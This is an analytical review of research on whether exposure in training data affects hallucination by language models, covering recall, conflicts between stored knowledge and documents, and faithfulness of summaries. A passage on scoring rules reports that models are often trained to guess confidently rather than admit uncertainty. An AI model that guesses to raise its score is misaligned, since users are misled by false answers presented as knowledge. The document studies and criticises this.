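The argument uses an estimation method that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is then about 20 per cent, because the number of species seen only once indicates how many others the birdwatcher has narrowly missed. Likewise, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20 per cent of further birthday statements will concern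 people whose birthday does not appear in the corpus at all.

A model can't learn those missing birthdays from its training data or infer them from a pattern. But pretraining teaches it to produce text like that data, in which dates are far more common than "I don't know". The model will therefore give a date at the usual rate and will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The proof uses the facts that occur once only to estimate how much the model never saw, so they need not be the facts it gets wrong.

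The singleton rate $sr$ is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, $N$. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err} \geq sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for a birthday). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration: how far the total probability that the model gives to its likelier statements differs from their share of the training data. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 8 per cent for a million training examples and 18 per cent for 100 million. The simple version of the result, in which the error rate is at least the singleton rate, is therefore accurate only for very large collections of facts.

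The theorem also assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about things in the same proportions as the training data mentions them. OpenAI's researchers argue that real conditions should make errors more common. The assumption that each answer is random and unrelated to the others is more restrictive. It fits birthdays, but a model can often work out an unfamiliar chemical reaction or the plural of an unfamiliar word from similar cases.

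Also, later training can remove a base model's calibration. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large. For this reason, OpenAI's researchers conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

The bound does not depend directly on how common a domain is. It could be high for a large domain whose facts seldom recur, such as local news, and close to zero for a smaller one whose facts recur constantly, such as school chemistry. The theorem could therefore predict more errors in the more frequent domain. To apply it, researchers would need to count the singletons in each domain and could not use the domain's share of the corpus as a substitute.

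### Predicting a single answer

Average accuracy over many questions can closely follow frequency even when individual answers are hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the frequency of a question's wording in the RedPajama corpus predicted a correct answer from two models trained on it, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well question frequency predicts whether the model answers correctly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly has a higher frequency than a randomly chosen one it answered wrongly, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two sets of questions without a supplied passage, the AUROC for question frequency was about 0.6. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better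 predictor.

An AUROC of 0.6 looks hard to reconcile with the steep rise that Kandpal and colleagues found, but the two results are closer than they seem. Suppose that half of a set of questions have few relevant documents and the model answers 25 per cent of them correctly, while the other half have many and it answers 55 per cent correctly, as in the BLOOM results. The well-documented half then supplies 69 per cent of the correct answers and 37.5 per cent of the wrong ones. Predicting correctness from document counts alone would give an AUROC of

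$$0.5 + \frac{0.69 - 0.375}{2} \approx 0.66$$

Single answers therefore remain hard to predict even when two domains differ greatly in average accuracy, so a weak result for single answers does not rule out a clear difference between the averages.

Zhang and colleagues' counting method probably weakened the link further, because a question's wording can be common in the training data without the answer appearing alongside it. They also found that 44 per cent of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open questions never occur in RedPajama. Many of these are ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him", so their absence is weak evidence about whether the training data covered the topic.

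Combining the counts with the model's own probabilities improved predictions. A simple classifier's accuracy rose from 59 to 73 per cent on NQ-Open, but only from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent on TriviaQA. Part of the counts' usefulness on NQ-Open may come from detecting a formatting fault, which is not evidence of what the model knows. The model sometimes repeated the marker "Q:" from its sample questions instead of answering, and one classifier used the counts to separate out a group of 57 wrong answers that included such cases.

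### Lack of knowledge and willingness to guess

A model that lacks a fact makes a false statement only if it guesses. If $a$ is the share of questions that it answers correctly and $g$ is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer, then

$$\text{share of false answers} = (1 - a) \times g$$

Frequency in training data affects $a$. The value of $g$ depends heavily on how developers train a model after pretraining, and it varies widely.

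Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures $g$ directly in its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and calls it the hallucination rate. The questions are factual, and the models may decline to answer. In the October 2026 version, the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model had answered more questions correctly. A model that knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions would make about 2 false statements at a rate of 4 per cent and about 24 at a rate of 59 per cent.

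The test also gives each model a net score, which rises with correct answers and falls with wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of questions correctly and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22 per cent wrongly. By the same formula, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a rate of 11 per cent, answered about 59 per cent correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

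How often a model guesses could also vary with the frequency of a topic, which would weaken or even reverse the link between frequency and hallucination. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 80 per cent of questions in a common domain and guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of the rest. It will make false statements on 12 per cent of all questions. In a rare domain, it might have learned only 40 per cent of the answers but guess wrongly on just 10 per cent of the rest, because it declines to answer most of them. It would then make false statements on 6 per cent of all questions. Premise 1 would be true of this model, yet it would hallucinate twice as often in the common domain.

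Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that models often give fluent false answers on rare topics, but also that training on human feedback can teach them to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. The prompts used by Kandpal and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues discouraged models from declining. Kandpal and colleagues' sample questions all came with answers. Smith and colleagues told the models to provide "only" the list, without commentary, and recorded just one outright refusal among 912 requests. Both studies are therefore good evidence of which facts models can recall, but weaker evidence of how often models make false claims when they are free to decline.

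Common ways of scoring models reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help. OpenAI's researchers examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90 per cent confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. Guessing then gains points on average only if the model's chance of being right is above 90 per cent. Two models with the same training data could hallucinate at very different rates if their developers optimised them for these different scoring rules.

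Results by domain would help show whether guessing and knowledge vary together. Artificial Analysis sorts its questions into six domains, including health, law and software engineering, but its published chart scales the scores within each domain, from the worst model to the best. The chart therefore shows which model does best on law, but not whether models do worse on law than on health. Raw scores would also be hard to interpret, because they depend partly on which questions remained after Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy for leading models.

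### The same comparison with a passage supplied

The link between frequency and accuracy changes when the model can read the answer. For each question from Natural Questions, Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia extract that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts, and ended up slightly higher for rare facts than for common ones, as it was in the human answers. The most likely reason is again that questions about rare facts are easier when the text is available. Familiarity with a fact may have helped the models find it in the extract, but not enough to outweigh this difference in difficulty.

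Zhang and colleagues also found no measurable relation between the frequency of a question's wording and whether the model answered correctly on CoQA, a test in which the answers are mostly short extracts from a supplied passage. But the model's answer was much more likely to be correct when it was a phrase that occurred often in RedPajama.

This second result could mean that models copy familiar phrases more reliably, which would support the help hypothesis. It could also be an effect of length, because short phrases occur more often than long ones in any corpus and short answers are easier to match exactly. If the reference answer is "white", a model that writes "a white cat with orange stripes" counts as hallucinating even if the passage supports every word. Zhang and colleagues' results give some support to this explanation, since the link became noticeably weaker when they replaced exact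 matching with a looser measure of overlap with the reference answer. Comparing only answers of the same length would show how much of the link remains.

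## When stored knowledge and the document disagree

Premise 2 is that a model draws on stored knowledge even when it has a source document. This is hard to test with accurate documents, because the output is the same whether the model uses the document or its stored knowledge. Researchers therefore create knowledge conflicts, in which a text contradicts a fact the model has probably stored, and record which version the model gives. If they also know how common each fact is in the training data, they can check whether common facts override the text more often, as the intrusion hypothesis predicts.

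### False capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this conflict with capital cities. A typical prompt stated "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "London" has followed the text, and one that answers "Warsaw" has answered from memory. Combining 248 countries and territories with each other's capitals gave 62,992 prompts. Because each country appears with every false capital, the design separates the effect of the country's frequency from that of the false capital's.

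Most of the tests used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, so Yu and colleagues could count names in the models' training data. The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often the models gave its memorised capital. Larger models also gave memorised answers more often, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion weights. This increase appeared first for the most frequent countries, and for rarer ones only in still larger models.

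The false capital's frequency in training data mattered too. Models gave the document's false answer more often when it was an obscure city such as Palikir than when it was a famous one such as Beijing. Perhaps training associates Beijing so strongly with China that the model gives little weight to a sentence placing it in another country.

The experiment did not exclude capitals that the models had never learned. A model cannot recall a capital it never learned, so part of the frequency effect could be due to premise 1, that models know fewer facts about countries that rarely appear in the training data.

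### The same test on 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion weights. They used 47,299 prompts about 218 countries and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or who founded a company. They used a general word list as a proxy for each country's frequency.

They also asked the models for the same facts without including a false statement. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights gave the correct capital for 85 per cent or more of the countries. Missing knowledge could therefore explain why memorised answers were infrequent for the rarest countries, but not why they kept becoming more frequent among the common ones. In Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, the rate of memorised answers was 16 per cent in the third-rarest tenth of countries and 75 per cent in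 the most common tenth. Missing knowledge was a serious problem for other facts. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book, so when they did not correct a false author, that is no evidence that they favour the text over stored knowledge.

Larger models gave more memorised answers for all six kinds of fact, although the pattern varied between model families. A country's frequency had a less general effect. Fouilhé and colleagues counted a model as showing this effect if the rank correlation between frequency and memorised answers was at least 0.3 and the share of memorised answers was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions, and they rated seven more as weak support. The table shows how much models differed.

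| Model | Memorised answers, rarest tenth of countries (%) | Memorised answers, most common tenth (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9 | 74.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0 | 65.9 | 0.68 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6 | 93.4 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.07 |

Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, showed no frequency effect. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The Qwen3 models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, and training on that much more text may store even rare facts so firmly that frequency stops making a difference. Alternatively, the word list may not reflect Qwen3's training data well.

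Neither explanation is enough alone, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B reportedly trained on the same number of tokens and do show the effect. The explanation based on the volume of text could still be right if only larger models have room to store rare facts firmly. Qwen3-Base-14B fits that account, since it gave memorised answers for about a quarter of both the rarest and the most common countries. The later version, Qwen3-14B, is less informative because it almost never gave a memorised answer, which left little room for frequency to make a difference.

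Even that near-perfect reliance on the text depended on how the prompt was worded. When Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement but replaced the question after it with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers rose from 0 to 95 per cent. The frequency analysis used only the original question, so a model that showed no frequency effect might show one with different wording.

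Post-training also changed the results, but not in a consistent direction. On the capitals, it lowered the rate of memorised answers by an average of 10 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 41 points in the instruction-tuned version of Ministral-3. Two models with equal exposure to a domain could therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on a document about it.

### One false sentence or a whole passage

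A source document is usually much longer than one sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. All 31 models then followed the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points, and 27 followed it at least 90 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B rose from 48 to 94 per cent.

Some of this increase may not come from the passage's content. On Pythia-2.8B, inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised use of the false capital from 29 to 93 per cent. In many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the unrelated paragraph lowered it. Only the coherent passage raised it in every family. Stating the false claim twice was enough to make every Pythia model follow it at least 85 per cent of the time. Documents often repeat their main facts, so stored knowledge should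 displace those facts less easily than details mentioned once.

The importance of coherence helps to explain a disagreement between earlier studies. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

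$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model still gave the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gave the substitute. This memorisation ratio rose from below 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

Those figures are for questions that Longpre and colleagues had used to train the models, and for new questions with the same answers. One model's ratio was 30 per cent on the training questions but 1.5 per cent on questions whose answers were not among the training answers. The models therefore probably learned most of what overrode the passages during this later training rather than during pretraining. Adding altered passages to the training questions cut the 30 per cent to 3 per cent, so models can learn to rely on a text without forgetting what they know.

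Other training choices had a similar effect. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) describes a model trained to answer from many passages at once. When every mention of the answer in those passages was false, its memorisation ratio was below 3.6 per cent on one set of questions and 8.5 per cent on another.

Swapping a name also leaves the rest of the passage supporting the original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly gave the original answer despite such edits. Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write new passages that supported the false answer throughout. Eight models given two of these passages and no other evidence kept their stored answer in only 2 to 16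 per cent of cases.

When the prompt instead contained one passage supporting each answer, the models chose their stored answer 43 to 65 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, but ChatGPT's 43 per cent is below an even split. The evidence is better for GPT-4, which kept its stored answer in about 65 per cent of cases overall and about 80 per cent for the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. The experiment included only answers that the models gave consistently, so having a stored answer does not fully explain the extra resistance on popular subjects. A model asked to summarise conflicting news reports might similarly favour the report that matches its memory.

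### After the model has committed to an answer

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 questions, split equally into three groups by their subjects' page views. Most of the questions were about creative works. In one condition, the prompt gave a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, and then asked the question. In another, the model first answered the question from memory. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question.

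The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in per cent.

| Model | Text alone, obscure subjects | Text alone, popular subjects | After committing, obscure subjects | After committing, popular subjects | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | −0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | −0.50 |
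| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | −0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | −0.45 |

When given the text alone, four of the models almost always followed it, regardless of the subject's popularity. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception and departed from the text more often on popular subjects. Jeripity Venkata found that Llama already had the correct answer stored for most of the questions on which it did so. A few of the false answers were also absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a living American politician.

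After committing to an answer, the models resisted more for popular subjects. The coefficient β describes this relationship in a logistic regression:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \ln(v+1)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model follows the text, $v$ is the number of monthly page views and $\alpha$ is a constant. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of following the text, so a probability of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. Increasing $\ln(v+1)$ by one multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$. For the five models, this cuts the odds by 31 to 40 per cent. (The paper does not state the base of its logarithm, but the percentages in the table fit the natural logarithm.)

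Each unit is about a 2.7-fold increase in page views, and the effect compounds. With Claude's β of −0.39, having 100 times as many page views multiplies the odds of following the text by $100^{-0.39}$, or about 0.17. Odds of 19 to 1 would fall to about 3 to 1, a drop in probability from 95 to 76 per cent. Gemini has the largest coefficient but almost no difference between the groups in the table. Its result also lost statistical significance when the analysis counted answers that matched neither the text nor the stored fact, so Jeripity Venkata treats it as only suggestive.

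Summarising is closer to the condition with the text alone, because a model asked to summarise an article has not normally stated its own version of the facts first, and the instruction directs it to the article. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer "based ONLY on" the document, and all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6 and 71 per cent. "Summarize the above article" is less strict than the first instruction, but much closer to it than to the second. These results suggest that current models seldom replace a clear statement in a short document with a remembered fact.

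A summary can still resemble the condition in which the model has already given an answer. A user may ask about an event early in a long conversation and supply an article later. A model might also write a remembered detail early in a summary and then keep later sentences consistent with it, although none of these experiments tested that.

Long documents are another possible exception. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, gave Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B a passage that contradicted their stored answer and surrounded it with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The models answered from memory more often as the text grew. Both models are small by current standards, and the rest of a long report, unlike the text added in this experiment, is usually related to its main points, so the result is only a reason to test long documents separately.

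### Copying from the text and adding from memory

Research on the inside of language models offers an explanation for how text and memory compete. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds something to the list. Layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and feed-forward layers transform the information at a single position. In simplified form, the model processes the prompt about Poland like this:

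1. When the model is about to write the answer, some attention heads find "London" earlier in the prompt and copy information about it to the current position. This makes "London" a more probable next word.
2. Feed-forward layers respond to the combination of "capital" and "Poland" by adding an association learned in training. This makes "Warsaw" more probable.
3. The last step converts the accumulated numbers into a probability for every word, and the larger contribution usually decides the answer.

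If training on a frequent fact strengthens the association in step 2, the model should follow a contradicting text less often for that fact.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for this competition in responses that people had checked against source texts, including summaries of news articles. They defined one score for each attention head and one for each feed-forward layer of Llama 2 7B. The score for a head measures how similar in meaning the words it attends to most are to the word the model is writing. The score for layer $l$ at word $n$ is

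$$\mathcal{P}_n^l = \mathrm{JSD}\left(q(x_n^{\mathrm{mid},l}) \,\|\, q(x_n^l)\right)$$

where $x_n^{\mathrm{mid},l}$ and $x_n^l$ are the lists of numbers just before and just after the feed-forward layer, and $q$ converts each of them into probabilities for the next word. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A high score therefore means that the layer changed the model's prediction a lot.

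Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 scored higher in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones. The heads most strongly linked to hallucination tended to be those that copy. Further analysis suggested that these heads usually attended to the right words, but that the model lost the information before writing. The later feed-forward layers scored higher when the model hallucinated. Sun and colleagues then disturbed the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward layers. Faithful responses were less probable after each change than after the same change to other heads or layers, so these components affect faithfulness rather than merely correlate with it.

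It is less clear that the feed-forward score measures stored facts. Feed-forward layers also contribute grammar, style and ordinary inference, any of which can change the next word. A high score could partly reflect a prediction that was still unsettled late in processing. The two scores together also separated faithful responses from hallucinated ones only moderately well. On the news summaries and other tasks, the better version of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, where 0.5 is chance.

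One of the comparisons by Sun and colleagues seems to support the help hypothesis. When the model had stored the correct answer, its copying heads used the text better and its later feed-forward layers added less. But the comparison was between faithful responses for which the model had stored the answer and hallucinated responses, so the differences could come from faithfulness rather than stored knowledge.

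Yu and colleagues manipulated a model, Pythia-1.4B, more directly. They found one attention head that promoted the memorised capital, so the division between heads that copy and layers that store is too neat. Reversing and reducing the head's contribution lowered memorised answers from 43 to 4 per cent and raised answers that followed the text from 26 to 86 per cent. It also removed the effect of a country's frequency. The change did not work on a broader set of facts, where it produced more invalid answers. The head seems to have dealt mainly with geography, so a method for suppressing stored knowledge in one domain may not work in another.

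Later papers disagree about how widely the explanation applies. *InterpDetect* describes late feed-forward layers as contributing too much when models answer financial questions. *FACTUM* examines citations that do not support the claims attached to them, and disputes that these errors come simply from models relying too much on stored knowledge.

### An argument from frequent associations

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a common association can override information in a prompt. In one of their examples, a car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because texts often connect short distances with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

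Their mathematical version treats the model as choosing between the correct interpretation of a prompt, $k^*$, and a tempting shortcut, $k_s$. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the shortcut given the prompt $z$ are

$$\frac{P(k_s \mid z)}{P(k^* \mid z)} = \frac{P(z \mid k_s)}{P(z \mid k^*)} \times \frac{\pi(k_s)}{\pi(k^*)}$$

where $\pi$ is the frequency of each interpretation in the training data. The first ratio on the right measures how well the prompt fits each interpretation. Suppose that the shortcut is 10 times as common but the prompt fits the correct interpretation 50 times better. The odds of the shortcut are then 10/50, or 0.2, and the model will probably answer correctly.

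The theorem by Hu and colleagues assumes that the prompt does not favour either of the two candidates, which sets the first ratio to 1. The result then depends only on the training frequencies, so the more common candidate must be the more probable one. Because the theorem assumes that the prompt's constraints have no influence on the choice, it cannot show that frequent associations override them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption covers a special case, in which the two candidates rarely appeared together in training. They also give a more general version, in which a large enough difference in frequency can still outweigh the prompt's influence if that influence has an upper limit. This version is reasonable, but it does not establish how large the differences are in practice.

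The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Models answered 2,925 questions that required choosing between two similar scientists, using a description that fitted both and a final fact that ruled one out. When the prompt gave only the scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent across eight model settings. In 36 to 80 per cent of these errors, depending on the setting, the model had correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts, so it had the knowledge but failed to use it. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate was 3.4 per cent and six of the eight settings produced no errors. This is the opposite of what one would expect if common associations often overrode what a model reads.

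Hu and colleagues measured each scientist's fame by the length, page views and links of the person's Wikipedia page, but did not measure how often anything appeared in the training data. In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2 per cent in those cases and 13.5 per cent in the others. The researchers conclude that the shortcut is a specific association, such as one between a scientist and an award, rather than a general preference for famous names. Another possibility is that models have learned more about famous scientists and can rule them out more easily, in which case familiarity helped.

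A second set of 500 everyday questions, similar to the car wash question, comes closer to testing the argument because the prompt contained the deciding information. Four models chose the wrong action in 3.6 to 36.4 per cent of cases. But the correct action often also required an inference, such as that a mechanic needs to see the tractor, so without training frequencies there is no way to tell whether a common association or poor reasoning caused the errors.

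### Contradicting a document and adding to it

In all of these experiments, the model must choose between conflicting answers, such as "London" in the text and "Warsaw" in its memory. Most extrinsic errors in summaries involve no such conflict. The correct "2016" in the Goldsmith summary contradicted nothing, because the article gave no year. A model could follow the document in every case of conflict and still add remembered facts that the document doesn't mention.

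The rates in this section could therefore underestimate how often stored knowledge enters summaries, because a document that omits a fact contains no word to compete with the stored one. Nothing in the Goldsmith article made another year more probable, so even a weak association with 2016 might have been enough to produce it. The rates could also be overestimates, since a model has to answer a question but can leave the year out of a summary. Measuring additions requires real summaries and a way to trace the source of their unsupported statements. Even then, popular subjects differ from obscure ones in more than their frequency, so isolating the effect of exposure would require experiments that vary it deliberately.

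## The study that tested the question on news, medicine and law

Ramprasad and colleagues came closer than anyone else to a direct test. They counted errors in real summaries from three domains and estimated the models' exposure to each domain. Their paper appeared in March 2024 and covers two models that are now very old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (the March 2023 version) and Google's Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion weights. Google made Flan-T5-XL by fine-tuning an existing model on 1,836 tasks phrased as instructions. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in detail.

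### How experts judged the summaries

The news articles came from two standard collections, XSum (BBC articles) and CNN/DailyMail. The medical documents were research papers from PubMed, and the legal documents were American bills from BillSum. Ramprasad and colleagues drew 50 documents at random from each domain and had both models summarise them using the same short prompt.

Two experts judged the summaries in each domain: linguists for news, attorneys for bills and doctors for medical papers. They first marked every summary sentence containing information that was neither in the source document nor easy to infer from it. In a second round, they labelled the errors as intrinsic or extrinsic and searched online to check the extrinsic ones. The label "nonfactual" covered any addition they could not confirm, so a true but obscure detail would count as nonfactual.

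The table shows the averages. The last row divides the third by the second.

| | News | Bills | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per source document | 26.44 | 78.41 | 79.95 |
| Sentences per summary | 3.43 | 3.59 | 4.01 |
| Unfaithful sentences per summary | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Unfaithful share of summary sentences | 13% | 11% | 4% |

Flan-T5 made more errors than GPT-3.5, but the domains followed a similar pattern for both models.

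### Which differences are larger than chance

The paper gives no significance tests for these rates, but a rough one is possible. If the averages cover both models, each domain has 100 summaries. That makes 44 unfaithful sentences out of 343 for news, 38 out of 359 for bills and 16 out of 401 for medical papers. The usual test for two proportions divides their difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

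Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two proportions, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of sentences, and $p$ is the proportion in both groups together. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96. For news and bills,

$$z = \frac{0.128 - 0.106}{0.024} \approx 0.9$$

If the models were equally faithful in both domains, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The value of $z$ is 4.4 for news and medical papers, and 3.5 for bills and medical papers.

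This test treats every sentence as an independent observation, which overstates the evidence. A confusing article can cause several errors in one summary, and both models summarised the same articles. If errors in sentences about the same article have correlation $\rho$, and there are $m$ such sentences (about 7.4 over the two summaries), the variance grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the factor is 2.9, and $z$ for news and medical papers falls from 4.4 to 2.6. It would drop below 1.96 only if $\rho$ were above about 0.6, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

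The contrast between news and "specialised domains" therefore depends almost entirely on the medical papers. If exposure to news caused the extra errors, summaries of bills should have been clearly more faithful than summaries of news, unless the models misread the bills often enough to cancel out that difference.

### How far the experts agreed

The two experts in each domain gave the same verdict on most sentences: 91 per cent for news, 79 per cent for bills and 93 per cent for medical papers. These figures are less impressive than they look, because most sentences contain no error and two people who mark very few sentences will agree on nearly all of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

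$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two doctors each marked 4 per cent of sentences at random, they would agree on $0.96^2 + 0.04^2$, or about 92 per cent. The real doctors agreed on 93 per cent, and their kappa was only 0.11. It was 0.17 for the attorneys and 0.65 for the linguists.

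Ramprasad and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to the rarity of errors. This is plausible for the medical papers but not for the bills. News and bills had similar error rates, and the agreement expected by chance was about 75 per cent in both, so the attorneys must have disagreed much more than the linguists about which sentences were wrong. This makes the 11 per cent for bills uncertain in a way that the significance test does not account for.

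Different experts checked each domain, so differences in how strict they were could also look like differences between the domains. Linguists checking news may have been more literal than doctors checking medical papers. A doctor might also overlook an added detail that any doctor would know to be true. Having the same people judge a sample from all three domains would have helped separate these effects, although a linguist may miss medical errors.

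### Additions in news, misreadings elsewhere

Extrinsic errors were more common in news, while errors in medicine and law were typically misunderstandings of the source. This is consistent with the idea that familiarity with a domain makes a model less likely to misread the source but more likely to add to it.

However, the published charts show each error type's share of a domain's errors, not how often it occurred. If misreadings made up 40 per cent of the errors in news and 80 per cent in medical papers, for example, the models would still have misread the news more often, with 0.18 misreadings per news summary and 0.13 per medical summary. The medical shares are also very imprecise because they are based on roughly 16 sentences, so moving one sentence to another category changes the shares of both categories by about 6 percentage points.

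The paper classes an error as "mixed" when the two experts gave the same sentence different labels. Mixed errors were most common in news. One summary named the winner of a book prize as "Jeffrey Silberman" and called the prize an award for the best book in the English language. One linguist labelled the sentence intrinsic because the article did not describe the prize that way. The other labelled it extrinsic because the article never gave Silberman's first name. Both were right, since the sentence contained two errors. The winner's real name is Steve Silberman, so the model did not get "Jeffrey" by remembering it.

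Another published example casts doubt on the labels. Two linguists marked an error in a summary sentence about Loretta Lynch, whose nomination as US attorney general was awaiting a Senate vote. One called the error intrinsic because her confirmation was in limbo, and the other called it extrinsic because the article did not mention the year of her nomination. But the article, as printed in the paper, opens with the same sentence, including the date "November 2014". Unless the paper prints the wrong text, the model copied the sentence word for word from its source.

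### Copying

Ramprasad and colleagues also measured extractiveness, the share of three-word sequences in a summary that appear in the source document. The models, especially Flan-T5, copied most from medical papers. The researchers consider this a likely reason for the low error rate in that domain, and suggest that models may copy more on unfamiliar subjects.

If so, familiarity with a subject could cause errors even when the model adds no memorized facts to the summary. A model trained on more text about a subject might rephrase more freely, and so make more mistakes. Instructing it to stay close to the original wording might then help more than instructing it to ignore background knowledge.

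The paper reports rank correlations between copying and faithfulness of 0.61 for news, 0.38 for bills and 0.16 for medical papers. Copying therefore predicted faithfulness least well for medical papers, the one domain whose low error rate it is supposed to explain. This is not strong evidence against the explanation, because most medical summaries contained no errors and so differed little in faithfulness.

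Copying text from the source does not guarantee a faithful summary either. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) assembled 457 unfaithful summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, all made up entirely of text copied from those articles. For example, a copied sentence that begins with "he" can mislead if it now follows a sentence about a different man.

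### Automatic metrics outside news

Expert annotation is expensive; the work cost about $3,000, and the doctors charged $50 an hour. Automatic metrics would allow far larger studies, so Ramprasad and colleagues checked four of them against the experts' judgements. QAFactEval and QuestEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary with those in the document. The two versions of SummaC test whether the document's sentences logically support the summary's. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the experts' judgements.

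| Metric | News | Bills | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
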